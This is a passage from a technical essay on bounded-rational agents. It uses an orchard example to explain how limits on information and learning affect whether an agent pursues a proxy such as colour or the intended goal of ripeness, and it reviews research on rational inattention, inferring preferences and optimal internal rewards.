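| No limit | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.25 |

At β = 0.5, the agent uses over nine-tenths of its information to decide about the ±4 fruits. This is a good use of it, because an agent with the same information rate but equal accuracy on all four kinds of fruit would be right 79% of the time and average only 0.72 points.

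Sometimes the agent does best by not distinguishing the fruits. If a second −1 fruit replaces the −4 fruit and β is lowered to 0.4, the best policy is to eat everything, which earns 0.75 points and uses no information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes this as the formation of a consideration set, where some options have no chance of being chosen in any situation and the agent considers only the rest. The agent in this orchard would look as if its goal were to eat fruit, which is cruder than eating good fruit. It reaches this goal by ignoring differences that are not worth the information needed to detect them, and it does not use any other feature of the fruit in their place.

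### Why colour does not take over from ripeness

In the original orchard, colour matches ripeness nine times in ten. A situation now includes both the ripeness and the colour of a fruit. The formula for q(a|x) depends on the situation only through the utilities U(x,a). A ripe red fruit and a ripe green fruit have the same utilities, so the agent eats them with the same probability at every value of β.

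We can also see this without the formula. Suppose an agent eats ripe red fruit more often than ripe green fruit, although both give the same reward. If we replace the two probabilities of eating with their average, weighted by how common each kind is, the agent's expected reward stays the same but its actions carry less information about the fruit. Any preference for red among equally ripe fruit therefore uses information without increasing reward.

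The red-eater uses 1 bit per fruit to earn its 0.4 points. An agent that responds only to ripeness, and gets it right 90% of the time, earns the same score with about 0.53 bits per fruit, and would still earn it where colour is unrelated to ripeness. So a limit on the rate alone makes the agent less accurate at choosing ripe fruit, and if anything discourages it from adopting the proxy.

The strength of this effect depends on how often the two goals disagree. If colour matched ripeness 999 times in 1,000, the red-eater would waste only about 0.01 bits per fruit. If colour always matched ripeness, the two goals would have the same rate and the same score. The formula would then not determine what the agent should do with a ripe green fruit, because such a fruit would have probability zero.

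Economists have studied the same property under the name "invariance under compression". Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, show that mutual information is the only cost with this property in a broad class, those that average a convex function of the agent's beliefs. They describe the result as an ideal form of limited attention, in which only information that affects payoffs matters. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that the property also holds for a wider family called α-mutual information, which includes costs outside that class. So the conclusion about colour doesn't depend on using exactly Shannon's measure.

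The derivation takes the agent's utilities as given. It finds the best policy for an agent that already values ripe fruit, not for one that must learn what to aim for with limited capacity.

### Does KL divergence measure a real cost?

People do not behave quite as the formula predicts. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) gives an example with 100 red and blue balls on a screen. A person can accept a bet that wins if most of the balls are blue and loses the same amount if most are red. The number of red balls is equally likely to be 40, 49, 51 or 60. If every bit of information were equally hard to acquire, the person would accept the bet as often with 40 red balls as with 49, because it wins the same amount in both cases. But 40 is much easier to tell from 60 than 49 is from 51.

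Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this kind of prediction in the laboratory. Invariance under compression described subjects' behaviour poorly when they had to judge the proportion of coloured balls. It was a reasonable approximation when they had to recognise letters, which have no such obvious scale of similarity. Subjects paid more attention when more was at stake, but the increase was typically smaller than the mutual-information model predicts. The results show that the difficulty of acquiring a bit of information can depend on what the information is about, but they concern human perception and don't tell us what is hard for a neural network.

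A more basic objection is that KL divergence compares only the start and end of a decision. Judging a fruit by smell and firmness may take ten times as many steps as judging it by colour, but if both methods take the agent from a fifty-fifty default to a definite choice, the KL divergence is exactly one bit in both cases. Ortega and Braun leave for future work the question of how their measure relates to the time and memory that algorithms need. Gottwald and Braun add that when several resources are limited at once, such as time, memory and power, no single measure of this kind can determine the best trade-off between them.

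The main reply is in an earlier paper, *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019). It starts from the smallest possible step in making a decision, called an elementary computation. If the agent begins with no preference among its options, each step moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. The mathematics comes from the reverse case, in which money moves from a richer person to a poorer one. Gottwald and Braun define a cost as any measure that rises with every such computation, and many measures qualify.

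KL divergence is the only measure of decision effort, up to a constant factor, that gives the same total however the agent divides a decision into stages. Under many of the other measures, dividing the decision can lower the total. The method can also matter a lot in practice. For example, checking a sorted list of N entries one by one may take N steps, while repeatedly halving the list takes about log₂ N. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that KL divergence measures the part of the effort that no better method can remove. They support this with the case of picking one option out of N = 2ᵏ equally likely ones. If a choice between two options counts as one unit, every measure in a large family gives a total of at least log₂ N units, which is the KL divergence in bits. Whether something similar holds in general is still an open question.

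They also prove that raising β in the KL solution makes the agent use more capacity on every qualifying measure, not only KL divergence. β is therefore a sensible scale of capacity even for someone who prefers another of these measures.

This is a good defence of KL divergence as a lower bound on the resources a choice requires, but it doesn't help much with proxies. The bound is the same for a definite choice by colour as for one by ripeness. An agent might choose by colour because of the difference in the resources the two choices actually require, which the bound leaves out.

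### How colour can take over after all

An agent can use a fruit's colour as a proxy for its ripeness if colour is easier to learn. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* describes an investor choosing between a local business and a foreign one that are equally promising. If the local one is easier to learn about, the investor should give it more attention, even though the same knowledge about either would be equally valuable. Walker-Jones proposes a measure of the difficulty of learning that allows for such differences and keeps much of the convenience of Shannon's measure.

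Even if every bit is equally hard to learn, some judgments can be harder to make than others, because the mutual information with the action measures only the information in the answer, not everything the agent had to learn to reach it. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) points out that an action can be independent of each of two facts and still depend on how they combine. For example, suppose a fruit is ripe if it either smells sweet or feels firm, but not both, and that half of all fruit smell sweet and half feel firm, independently. An agent that judges ripeness perfectly has a rate of one bit, but it has to learn two bits, one about smell and one about firmness, whereas an agent that judges by colour has to learn only one.

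Suppose the agent loses c points for each bit it takes in, and either learns a cue completely or ignores it. It nets 0.5 − 2c points per fruit if it judges by smell and firmness, and 0.4 − c if it judges by colour. Colour is the better choice when c is between 0.1 and 0.4, and above 0.4 it is no longer worth using. When only actions were penalised, colour was the wasteful choice. We would need experiments to find out whether neural networks face similar differences between cues.

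A restricted class of policies can have the same effect. The averaging argument assumes that the agent could treat ripe red and ripe green fruit alike, and a small network may have no way to do so. Gottwald and Braun allow for this by letting the agent search only a subset of all possible policies. In the extreme case, a network can respond to nothing but colour. A red fruit is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and a green one −0.8, so the best policy of this kind eats red fruit with probability

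e^(0.8β) / (e^(0.8β) + 1).

This is the same formula as before, with the average value of each colour in place of the value of each fruit.

Real networks are somewhere between this extreme and the unrestricted policies of the theory. Leibfried and Braun apply the rate penalty to networks by adjusting the weights step by step, which avoids storing a separate policy for every situation. On a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the penalty prevented overfitting and gave results competitive with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The penalty can therefore be useful in practice, but the experiment did not test which cue a network relies on when several would work.

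Colour can also matter because the agent can't observe other facts about a fruit. If it has no sense of smell or touch, the best it can do is respond to the average value of fruit of each colour, and the formula for the colour-only network applies again.

An agent that picks fruit by colour may be pursuing ripe fruit with the only evidence it has, so its choices don't show that its goal is red fruit. Offering it ripe green fruit would be a fair test of its goal only once it had a reliable ripeness sensor and had learned what the readings mean.

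## Can compressing what an agent learns change its goal?

Compression can change what an agent effectively pursues even if its utilities stay the same. Suppose the agent never acts on the full situation x, only on a code t, and several situations share each code. It has to treat those situations alike, so its best action is the one with the highest average utility over all of them:

a*(t) = argmaxₐ Ū(t,a), where Ū(t,a) = Σₓ p(x|t) U(x,a).

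Ū is the agent's effective objective. It combines the utility U with p(x|t), the frequency of each situation x among those that shared the code t in training. If those frequencies change, Ū no longer matches the actual utility of the agent's actions, even if the designers got U exactly right.

### When colour stops predicting ripeness

If the code keeps only a fruit's colour, eating a red fruit has an effective value of +0.8, as before, because 90% of red fruit in training is ripe. In a new orchard where only 30% of red fruit is ripe, eating a red fruit is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, but the agent still acts on +0.8. It eats every red fruit it meets and loses an average of 0.4 points each time.

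Whether the agent recovers depends on what it has stored. If it treats red only as a sign of ripeness, it can revise that belief. Suppose it can tell after each bite whether the fruit was ripe. An unripe red fruit is seven times as likely in the new orchard as in the old one, and a ripe red fruit is a third as likely. On average, each bite gives about 1.5 bits of evidence for the change. An agent that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the change would typically conclude that it had happened after about seven red fruits.

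An agent that stores only the result, +0.8 for red, has no belief about ripeness. It behaves the same way but needs less memory, because one number per colour replaces a set of utilities and a set of frequencies. Compression can therefore replace the belief with something that works like a taste for red.

If the environment keeps changing, the agent has to keep learning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) considers a decision-maker that receives coded messages about a changing environment. It can always take the best action only if the messages carry more bits per period than the entropy rate of the best action, which is the uncertainty added each period. If red and green had a 1% chance of swapping roles each morning, the entropy rate would be H(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits a day. A network with fixed weights and no memory cannot take in even this small amount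 of information.

### Choosing what to learn

A limit on what an agent can learn about its environment may give it a reason to prefer colour to ripeness, but a limit on the information in its actions does not. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) contrast these two limits in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*. The orchard agent needs information about the current fruit every time it acts, but it only has to learn once which kinds of fruit are ripe.

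Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, propose a way for an agent to choose what to learn when finding the best action would take too long. They study bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Let E be the unknown environment and A* the best action in it. The agent aims to learn a target action Ã, which may be worse than A* but easier to identify. At each time t, it chooses the target that minimises

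I_t(E; Ã) + β E_t[(r̄(A*) − r̄(Ã))²].

The first term is the information about the environment that the agent still needs to identify the target. In the second, r̄ is an action's average reward, so the bracket is the reward lost by settling for the target. The designer sets β, and a larger β puts more weight on reward.

In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the learning target χ be anything that depends on the environment E. They minimise the mutual information I(E; χ) between the two, subject to a cap on the expected loss. Their motivating example is learning to play Go using only a mobile phone's hardware, where a designer might have to accept much weaker play.

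The bandit version applies to the orchard if we treat each rule for eating fruit as an arm. Suppose the agent knows that one colour matches ripeness nine times in ten, but not which colour. It also knows that fruit comes in four equally common combinations of smell and firmness and that two of them are ripe, but not which two. There are six possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

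| Target | Bits to learn | Points lost per fruit | Total to minimise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave all fruit alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25β |
| Eat by colour | 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.01β |
| Eat by smell and firmness | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

For β between about 4 and 158, the agent does best by learning the colour rule. (Allowing random mixtures of rules widens this range only slightly.) Both ways of choosing fruit have the same rate, 1 bit per fruit, but the colour rule takes less learning.

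The proxy also becomes harder to give up once the agent has learned it. An agent that already knows which colour to eat needs no additional bits for that rule, so its total falls to 0.01β. Smell and firmness are then the better target only if β is above about 258.

Having more time favours the intended goal. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that, over T steps with β = T/Γ, the agent's expected total loss is at most

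2√(Γ T I(E; Ã)) + 2Tε

for every possible target Ã. Here Γ is a cap on the squared loss per bit that the agent gains, and ε is the target's root-mean-square shortfall in reward. The loss from learning grows only with the square root of time, while the loss from settling for a worse action grows in proportion to time. If Γ were 1, the orchard agent would start by aiming for the colour rule if it expected to meet 100 fruits, and for the ripeness rule if it expected to meet 200.

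In the experiments, the agent recalculated its target at every step. With β near zero, it acted at random. With a very large β, it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one guess about the environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. With some values in between, it found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. An easier target can therefore help an agent reach the intended goal.

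Unlike ordinary neural networks, these agents calculate their targets explicitly, so the theory shows when a proxy is worth learning but not that gradient descent will find it.

### Learning a simplified world

Agents that plan ahead need a model of their environment. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the same approach to it. Instead of the true model M*, the agent learns a simplified model M̃ that minimises

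I(M*; M̃) subject to E[d(M*, M̃)] ≤ D.

Two models are value equivalent if they always agree on an action's immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, for every policy and value function (a way of assigning values to states) in a chosen set. The distortion d is the largest squared disagreement between the models over that set and all states. The orchard agent's model can omit the shape of the leaves because no points depend on it.

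In their example, an agent acts in N worlds at once, and the nth world gives a reward of at most 1/n. If N is 1,000, the first 100 worlds account for 69% of the maximum reward. An agent with little capacity could learn those and ignore the other 900, whereas a standard Thompson-sampling agent would keep trying to learn them all.

A model that keeps only colour does badly by this measure. It assigns +0.8 to eating an unripe red fruit instead of −1, a squared error of 3.24 however rare such fruit is. The bandit calculation averaged over fruit before squaring, so the colour rule had a distortion of only 0.01. So whether compression preserves the intended goal can depend on how the designer measures the loss.

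Whether compression changes the goal can also depend on the chosen set of policies. Arumugam and Van Roy cite a proof by Grimm and colleagues that if the set includes every policy and every value function, only the true model is exactly equivalent. Smaller sets allow more models. Suppose the set contains only policies that leave green fruit alone. A simplified model can then assign any value to eating ripe green fruit, including −1, and an agent that later plans with this model might avoid that fruit. The compression would have preserved everything relevant to the chosen policies but changed what the agent pursues when it departs from them.

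### Detours that save information

Penalising information use can also make an agent favour intermediate states that have no value in themselves. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) study agents that move through a square grid to a goal, with a penalty of one point per step. The agents also incur an information penalty whenever their choice of move departs from their average habits along the way, so moving in the same direction everywhere incurs none. The agents minimise the sum of the two penalties, which is the free energy used above with its sign reversed.

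In a five-by-five grid, an agent optimised mostly for speed needed 5.42 bits to get from a corner to the centre, but only 1.42 bits to get from the centre to a corner. Both routes take four steps. Reaching a corner takes fewer bits because the walls stop the agent from overshooting.

As the penalty on information increased, corners and edges became useful waypoints. In a seven-by-seven grid with diagonal moves and β = 0.07, one agent started three moves from its goal. Going to a corner first took at least seven moves but reduced the combined penalty for moves and information by about 19%.

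The largest reduction in expected total cost, 85%, came at β = 0.01, when the agent started in a corner and the goal was the adjacent square. The penalty on information was so high that the agent had to behave almost identically everywhere, and in the corner it had only a 1.6% chance per step of moving onto the goal. Its expected total cost was 73.9. Using one policy to reach the square diagonally next to the corner and another to go on to the goal lowered this to 10.92.

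These figures leave out what it takes to keep track of which policy is in use, so they overstate the savings. Agents' preference for corners also depends on the rule that hitting a wall wastes only one step. Archer and colleagues point out that a substantial penalty for hitting walls would make agents avoid the corners.

The researchers searched for good waypoints and imposed them as subgoals, so the agents did not come to value corners for their own sake. Archer and colleagues compare the use of waypoints to a technique mountaineers use in fog, when they aim to one side of their destination, reach a fence, and follow it the rest of the way. Someone who saw only the first part of the walk might think they were heading for the fence.

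### The same behaviour from two different goals

An agent that pursues the intended goal under tight limits can behave exactly like one that pursues a proxy under loose limits. Suppose one orchard agent values ripe fruit at +1 and unripe fruit at −1, sees only colour, and has β = 5. Another sees everything, values red fruit at +1 and green fruit at −1, and has β = 4. If both eat half the time by default, each eats red fruit with probability

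e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98.

They also treat green fruit alike, so no choice between fruits in the training orchard can tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result while studying whether a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the agent's limits and biases and turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of the red-eater's policy therefore would not show whether it was pursuing ripe fruit, red fruit or long walks.

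Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, provided that the programming language handles a few basic operations concisely. In one, the agent values nothing and simply follows its policy. In another, it values doing whatever its policy prescribes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so "it likes ripe fruit and tries to get it" is about as simple as "it hates ripe fruit and tries to get what it hates".

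They also argue that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of information to describe and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. But a long explanation may still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If an agent's behaviour comes from a goal and a poor sensor, a description of those two parts could be shorter than a list of its choices. Even then, the problem of reversed signs would remain.

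Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about planners or rewards that we can't get from observation alone. For artificial agents, it would help a good deal to make the modest assumption that relaxing a limit makes the agent better at pursuing the same goal as before. If better information leads the orchard agent to more ripe fruit, this rules out the theory that it hates ripe fruit. The assumption also suggests several experiments.

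For instance, we could offer the agent a reliable ripeness test in exchange for points. In the training orchard, knowing which fruit is ripe would raise its average score from 0.4 to 0.5 points, so an agent that pursues ripe fruit should trade up to 0.1 points for each test, while one that pursues red fruit should trade none. We would have to teach the agent what the test measures without rewarding it for eating ripe fruit.

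We could also move it to the orchard where 30% of red fruit is ripe, keep its weights fixed, and let it find out what it has eaten. If it soon stopped eating red fruit, that would be good evidence that it had been using red as a sign of ripeness. If it kept eating red fruit, it might be pursuing red fruit or be unable to learn from what it had eaten.

Another approach is to vary a limit gradually, but we need to know which limit we are changing. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent choosing among three options whose rewards it expected to average −1, 0 and 1, with some uncertainty about each. When the penalty for using information was small, the agent explored all three. With a moderate penalty it always chose the option that looked best, and with a very large one it chose at random.

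A large penalty on information cannot by itself explain the random choices. Always choosing the arm that looks best requires no more information about the environment than choosing at random, and it gets more reward. More likely, the algorithm starts with equal probabilities and stops after a fixed number of rounds, before it has found the best policy. If so, a limit on computation caused part of the effect that seemed to come from the limit on information.

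Evidence from inside the network can also help. If the orchard agent represents ripeness accurately and can use it in other tasks, but still eats by colour, then poor information no longer explains its choices well. If it does not represent ripeness at all, it could have either goal.

All these tests relax a limit on an agent that has already been trained. Training a larger network from scratch would be a different experiment, because the new network might learn a different goal. If it ate only ripe fruit, we would still not know whether the smaller network had been pursuing ripe fruit or red fruit.

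## When does a limited agent do better with a goal that is not its designer's?

If an agent achieves little by pursuing its designer's goal, the designer may do better by giving it a different one. Reinforcement learning is well suited to studying this because a researcher can write down the agent's goal as a reward and then change it. The agent tries to maximise this internal reward, while the designer judges its behaviour by a separate measure. For instance, Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that a designer who only wants a chess program to win might still reward it for taking the opponent's queen.

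The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads a particular agent to score best on the designer's measure:

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩].

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards that the designer considers, G(R) is the agent with internal reward R, and M is its environment. The history h records everything the agent observes and does there, and U is the designer's measure. The agent's limits are part of G, so two agents in the same environment may need different internal rewards.

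If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, the best internal reward in 𝓡 scores at least as well as the designer's. An unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward, because it already gets the best possible score by pursuing the designer's, so any gain must come from the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjectured that limited agents would often gain, and ran five experiments to illustrate this.

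### Planning too few steps ahead

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's measure is the number of worms eaten per step. The bird sees the whole grid, but its limited computation lets it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions it needs to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ends with a worm. If it looks only three steps ahead and the worm is further away, all its plans seem equally worthless, so it moves at random.

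The researchers considered internal rewards of the form

R = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is zero for an action that the bird has only just taken there, and close to 1 for one it has long neglected. The designer's own reward has β_E = 1 and β_c = 0. The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9.

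At planning depth 0 the bird did not plan, so changing its reward had no effect. From depth 8 upwards, the designer's reward produced the best behaviour. Between these depths, a reward for neglected actions made the bird search the corridors systematically, and it ate more worms. At some depths it did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. An agent benefits most from a different goal when it has enough capacity to act on that goal but too little to do well with the designer's. Sorg and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may hold for other kinds of limit.

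### Searching for hidden food

In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could not see the worm until it reached the worm's location. Its representation of its situation included only its location, whether it was hungry, and whether there was a worm in front of it, so it had no record of where it had already looked. The researchers ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

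| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did about 700 times worse than if it had moved at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the bird's model of the world, which wrongly predicts more food at the place where the bird just found a worm. The next worm always appears somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck.

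The best internal reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on neglected actions. The bird's model was still wrong about where the food was, but the reward for neglected actions kept it moving. It ate about 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, which kept track of where it had looked. Without the small weight on eating, the bird would have had no particular reason to eat a worm when it found one.

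Reward shaping, a more familiar way to help agents learn, would not have worked here. Its standard form adds bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged, and their influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that this is of limited use to an agent that can't reach the best policy, or to one for which waiting in the wrong place is best according to its own faulty model. The bird has to keep exploring all its life, so the change to its goal has to be permanent.

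### Avoiding what the agent cannot model

The third experiment uses a world called the Dark Room, where food alternates between the two right-hand corners. A dark room in the middle covers two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

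This time the researchers allowed a reward or penalty for being in places where the bird's model had recently made errors, and another for actions that it had seldom tried. The best internal reward gave eating a weight of 0.267, model errors −0.963 and seldom-tried actions 0.047. The last term encouraged the bird to build a model. The bird then took the longer route, avoiding the dark room.

The precise weights might have suited only this world, so the researchers also tested them in a Windy world, where a fan blows the bird away from the food whenever it steps on a particular square. In the bird's model, its movements don't depend on where the food is, so it keeps trying to push past the fan. The researchers also found the best reward for the Windy world, tried each world's best reward in the other, and tested a single reward with rounded weights in both.

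| Internal reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Agent that takes the best long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The internal rewards transferred well because in both worlds there was one small area that the bird could not model, and there was another route. Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary. If the only food were in the area that the bird could not model, the same penalty could keep the bird away from the food.

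### When the best goal reverses the designer's preferences

The best internal reward can rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer. In an experiment by Sorg, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish worth 1 point. The agent learns by trial and error and has a fixed lifetime. It learns to eat worms easily but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

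For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it. The best internal reward then strongly rewards eating worms and penalises eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps the signs are reversed, and a penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's ranking, the agent did not switch to fishing until its lifetime was about 40,000 steps. (Sorg allowed this agent the best constant to add to all its rewards, since that can change how it explores.)

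The more often the agent explored by acting at random, the more likely it was to eat the worm on the way to the fish, and the longer its lifetime had to be before fishing became worthwhile. So to tell which goal is best for an agent, we need to know how it learns and how long it will live, as well as what the designer wants and how the environment works.

Singh and colleagues found a milder case when they compared 54,000 internal rewards for agents in a grid with two boxes that might contain food. In one condition, no food appeared for the first half of each agent's life, but the best reward still made opening a box less unpleasant than doing anything else when the agent was hungry. The agent practised opening boxes and was ready when the food appeared. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents often failed to stop and eat.

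### Why people want food as well as descendants

Evolution is the most familiar example of proxy goals. Natural selection favours people who leave descendants, but people also want food, sex and status for their own sake. Evolution has no intended goal, but reproductive success acts as the training signal. Singh and colleagues treat the origin of these desires as an optimal reward problem in which fitness is the designer's measure of success.

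Sorg credits the economic model in Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) with influencing his work. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people didn't evolve with the sole goal of having as many descendants as possible, leaving them to work out how to achieve it. They argue that this would be best for someone who fully understood how the world works, but not for someone who makes systematic mistakes.

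In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. It succeeds, meaning it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It receives a signal about each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success is worth 1 to the individual and failure 0. Accepting also brings a bonus y, which represents a taste for food.

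Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of accepting, and let δ be the individual's estimate of it. The individual accepts if y + δ > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1 is that the bonus that maximises the chance of success satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The individual is indifferent when its estimate δ equals −y. If accepting is better than rejecting on average in these cases, a slightly larger bonus y would make the individual accept and raise its chance of success. If accepting is worse on average, a smaller bonus would help. So at the best bonus, the two options must be equally good on average in these cases. The proof assumes that the average Δ never falls as δ rises. The best bonus is zero only if the options really are equally good on average when the individual judges them to be equal.

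### Correcting the error at the margin

One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows how to find the bonus. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the individual observes it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the individual's signal about it, s_q, is a random number between 0 and 1 that contains no information. The individual treats both signals as the true probabilities, so δ = p − s_q.

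Now suppose the estimate is some negative number t. Since s_q = p − t and cannot be more than 1, p must be between 0 and 1 + t, with every value equally likely. The average of p is therefore (1 + t)/2. The same formula holds when t is positive, because p must then be between t and 1. Subtracting q gives

E[Δ | δ = t] = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2.

This is zero when t = −1/3, so the best bonus is y = 1/3.

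Without the bonus, the individual succeeds half the time, which is no better than accepting every option. With it, the success rate rises to about 52.5%. An individual that knew q would accept whenever p was above 1/3 and succeed about 55.6% of the time. The bonus recovers a little under half of what the individual loses by not knowing q.

The best bonus is 1/3, twice the average advantage of accepting over rejecting, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The individual's estimate of this advantage averages zero, so a bonus of 1/6 would correct the average error. But the bonus affects the choice only when the individual is close to indifferent, so it has to correct the error in those cases.

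The two corrections can have opposite signs. Suppose E[Δ | δ = t] = 0.1 + 0.5t and the individual's estimate averages 0.6. The true average is 0.4, so the individual overrates accepting by 0.2 on average. But the best bonus is 0.1/0.5 = +0.2, which makes it accept more often, because it underrates accepting when it is nearly indifferent.

If the slope were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the formula would give a bonus of 2. An estimated difference between two probabilities can't be less than −1, so the individual would accept no matter what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with blinking. We can delay blinking for a few seconds, but we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that we should stop altogether.

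The best bonus can also depend on which options are in view. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but judge poorly whether they can safely skip a meal. If so, the desire for a steak should influence someone who has one in front of them more than someone deciding whether to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection could achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. They suggest this explains why people who want to save their appetite put the cashews away, and why such inner conflicts need not be evolutionary mistakes.

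### Why not give the individual better beliefs?

As with colour and ripeness in the orchard, a built-in belief could produce the same behaviour as a taste. A person who added 1/3 to every estimate of the advantage of eating would behave exactly like one with a bonus of 1/3 for eating, but could correct the mistake after learning the true probabilities.

Samuelson and Swinkels recognise that their result depends on a limit on beliefs. If selection could give the individual the right beliefs for every situation, there would be no need for a bonus. They argue that selection can easily make someone like carrots slightly more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error.

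If q were always 1/3 in the model, a better rule for interpreting signals could improve the individual's beliefs enough to make the best bonus zero. But if the individual faced many situations with different values of q, any one rule would remove the need for a bonus in only one of them. Whether the same reasoning applies to a neural network depends on whether its beliefs are also harder to correct than its goals.

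### Too few children to learn from

Even an individual that learned from experience would find its descendants a poor guide, because it has so few of them. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) makes this small-sample argument, and *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a simple example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once and commits to the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie, will choose B, the worse option, a third of the time.

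Someone born with a preference for A always chooses A and averages 5/3 offspring, while the experimenter averages 14/9. With this 7% advantage per generation, the person born with the preference would have roughly twice as many descendants as the experimenter after ten generations, even if we ignore any losses from the trials. The inborn preference in effect replaces one person's experience with that of many ancestors.

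A taste for food also has the advantage that people eat much more often than they have children. Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead and then had to score the position. The score for a piece could come from analysis of many complete games, so the program did not have to work out the piece's value while playing.

Individuals still need to learn about their surroundings. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows in a more formal model that a simple rule based on the right utility function can cope with gambles with unknown odds, even if the individual forms no beliefs about probabilities.

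### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how a desire should combine what ancestors experienced with what an individual can observe. Suppose the best action is some unknown number σ, and choosing x gives fitness y = −(x − σ)². The ancestral environment provides an estimate s of this number, which the individual does not know, and the individual has its own independent estimate t. The best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is higher the more precise s is relative to t. Rayo and Robson show that the individual will choose this if its utility is

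U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

Suppose s = 10, t = 5, and the ancestral estimate is four times as precise as the individual's own, so that λ = 0.8. An individual that cared only about fitness would choose 5. With the extra term, which has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, it chooses 9. It finds actions near 10 more attractive without ever learning that its ancestors' experience favors them. This weight is right only for an individual whose own information is this imprecise relative to the ancestral estimate.

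They prove a more general result for a class of problems where higher values of either signal call for more of every action. In these problems, fitness plus a suitable correction term produces the best choice that the two sources of information allow, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's model the bonus is usually only the best compromise.

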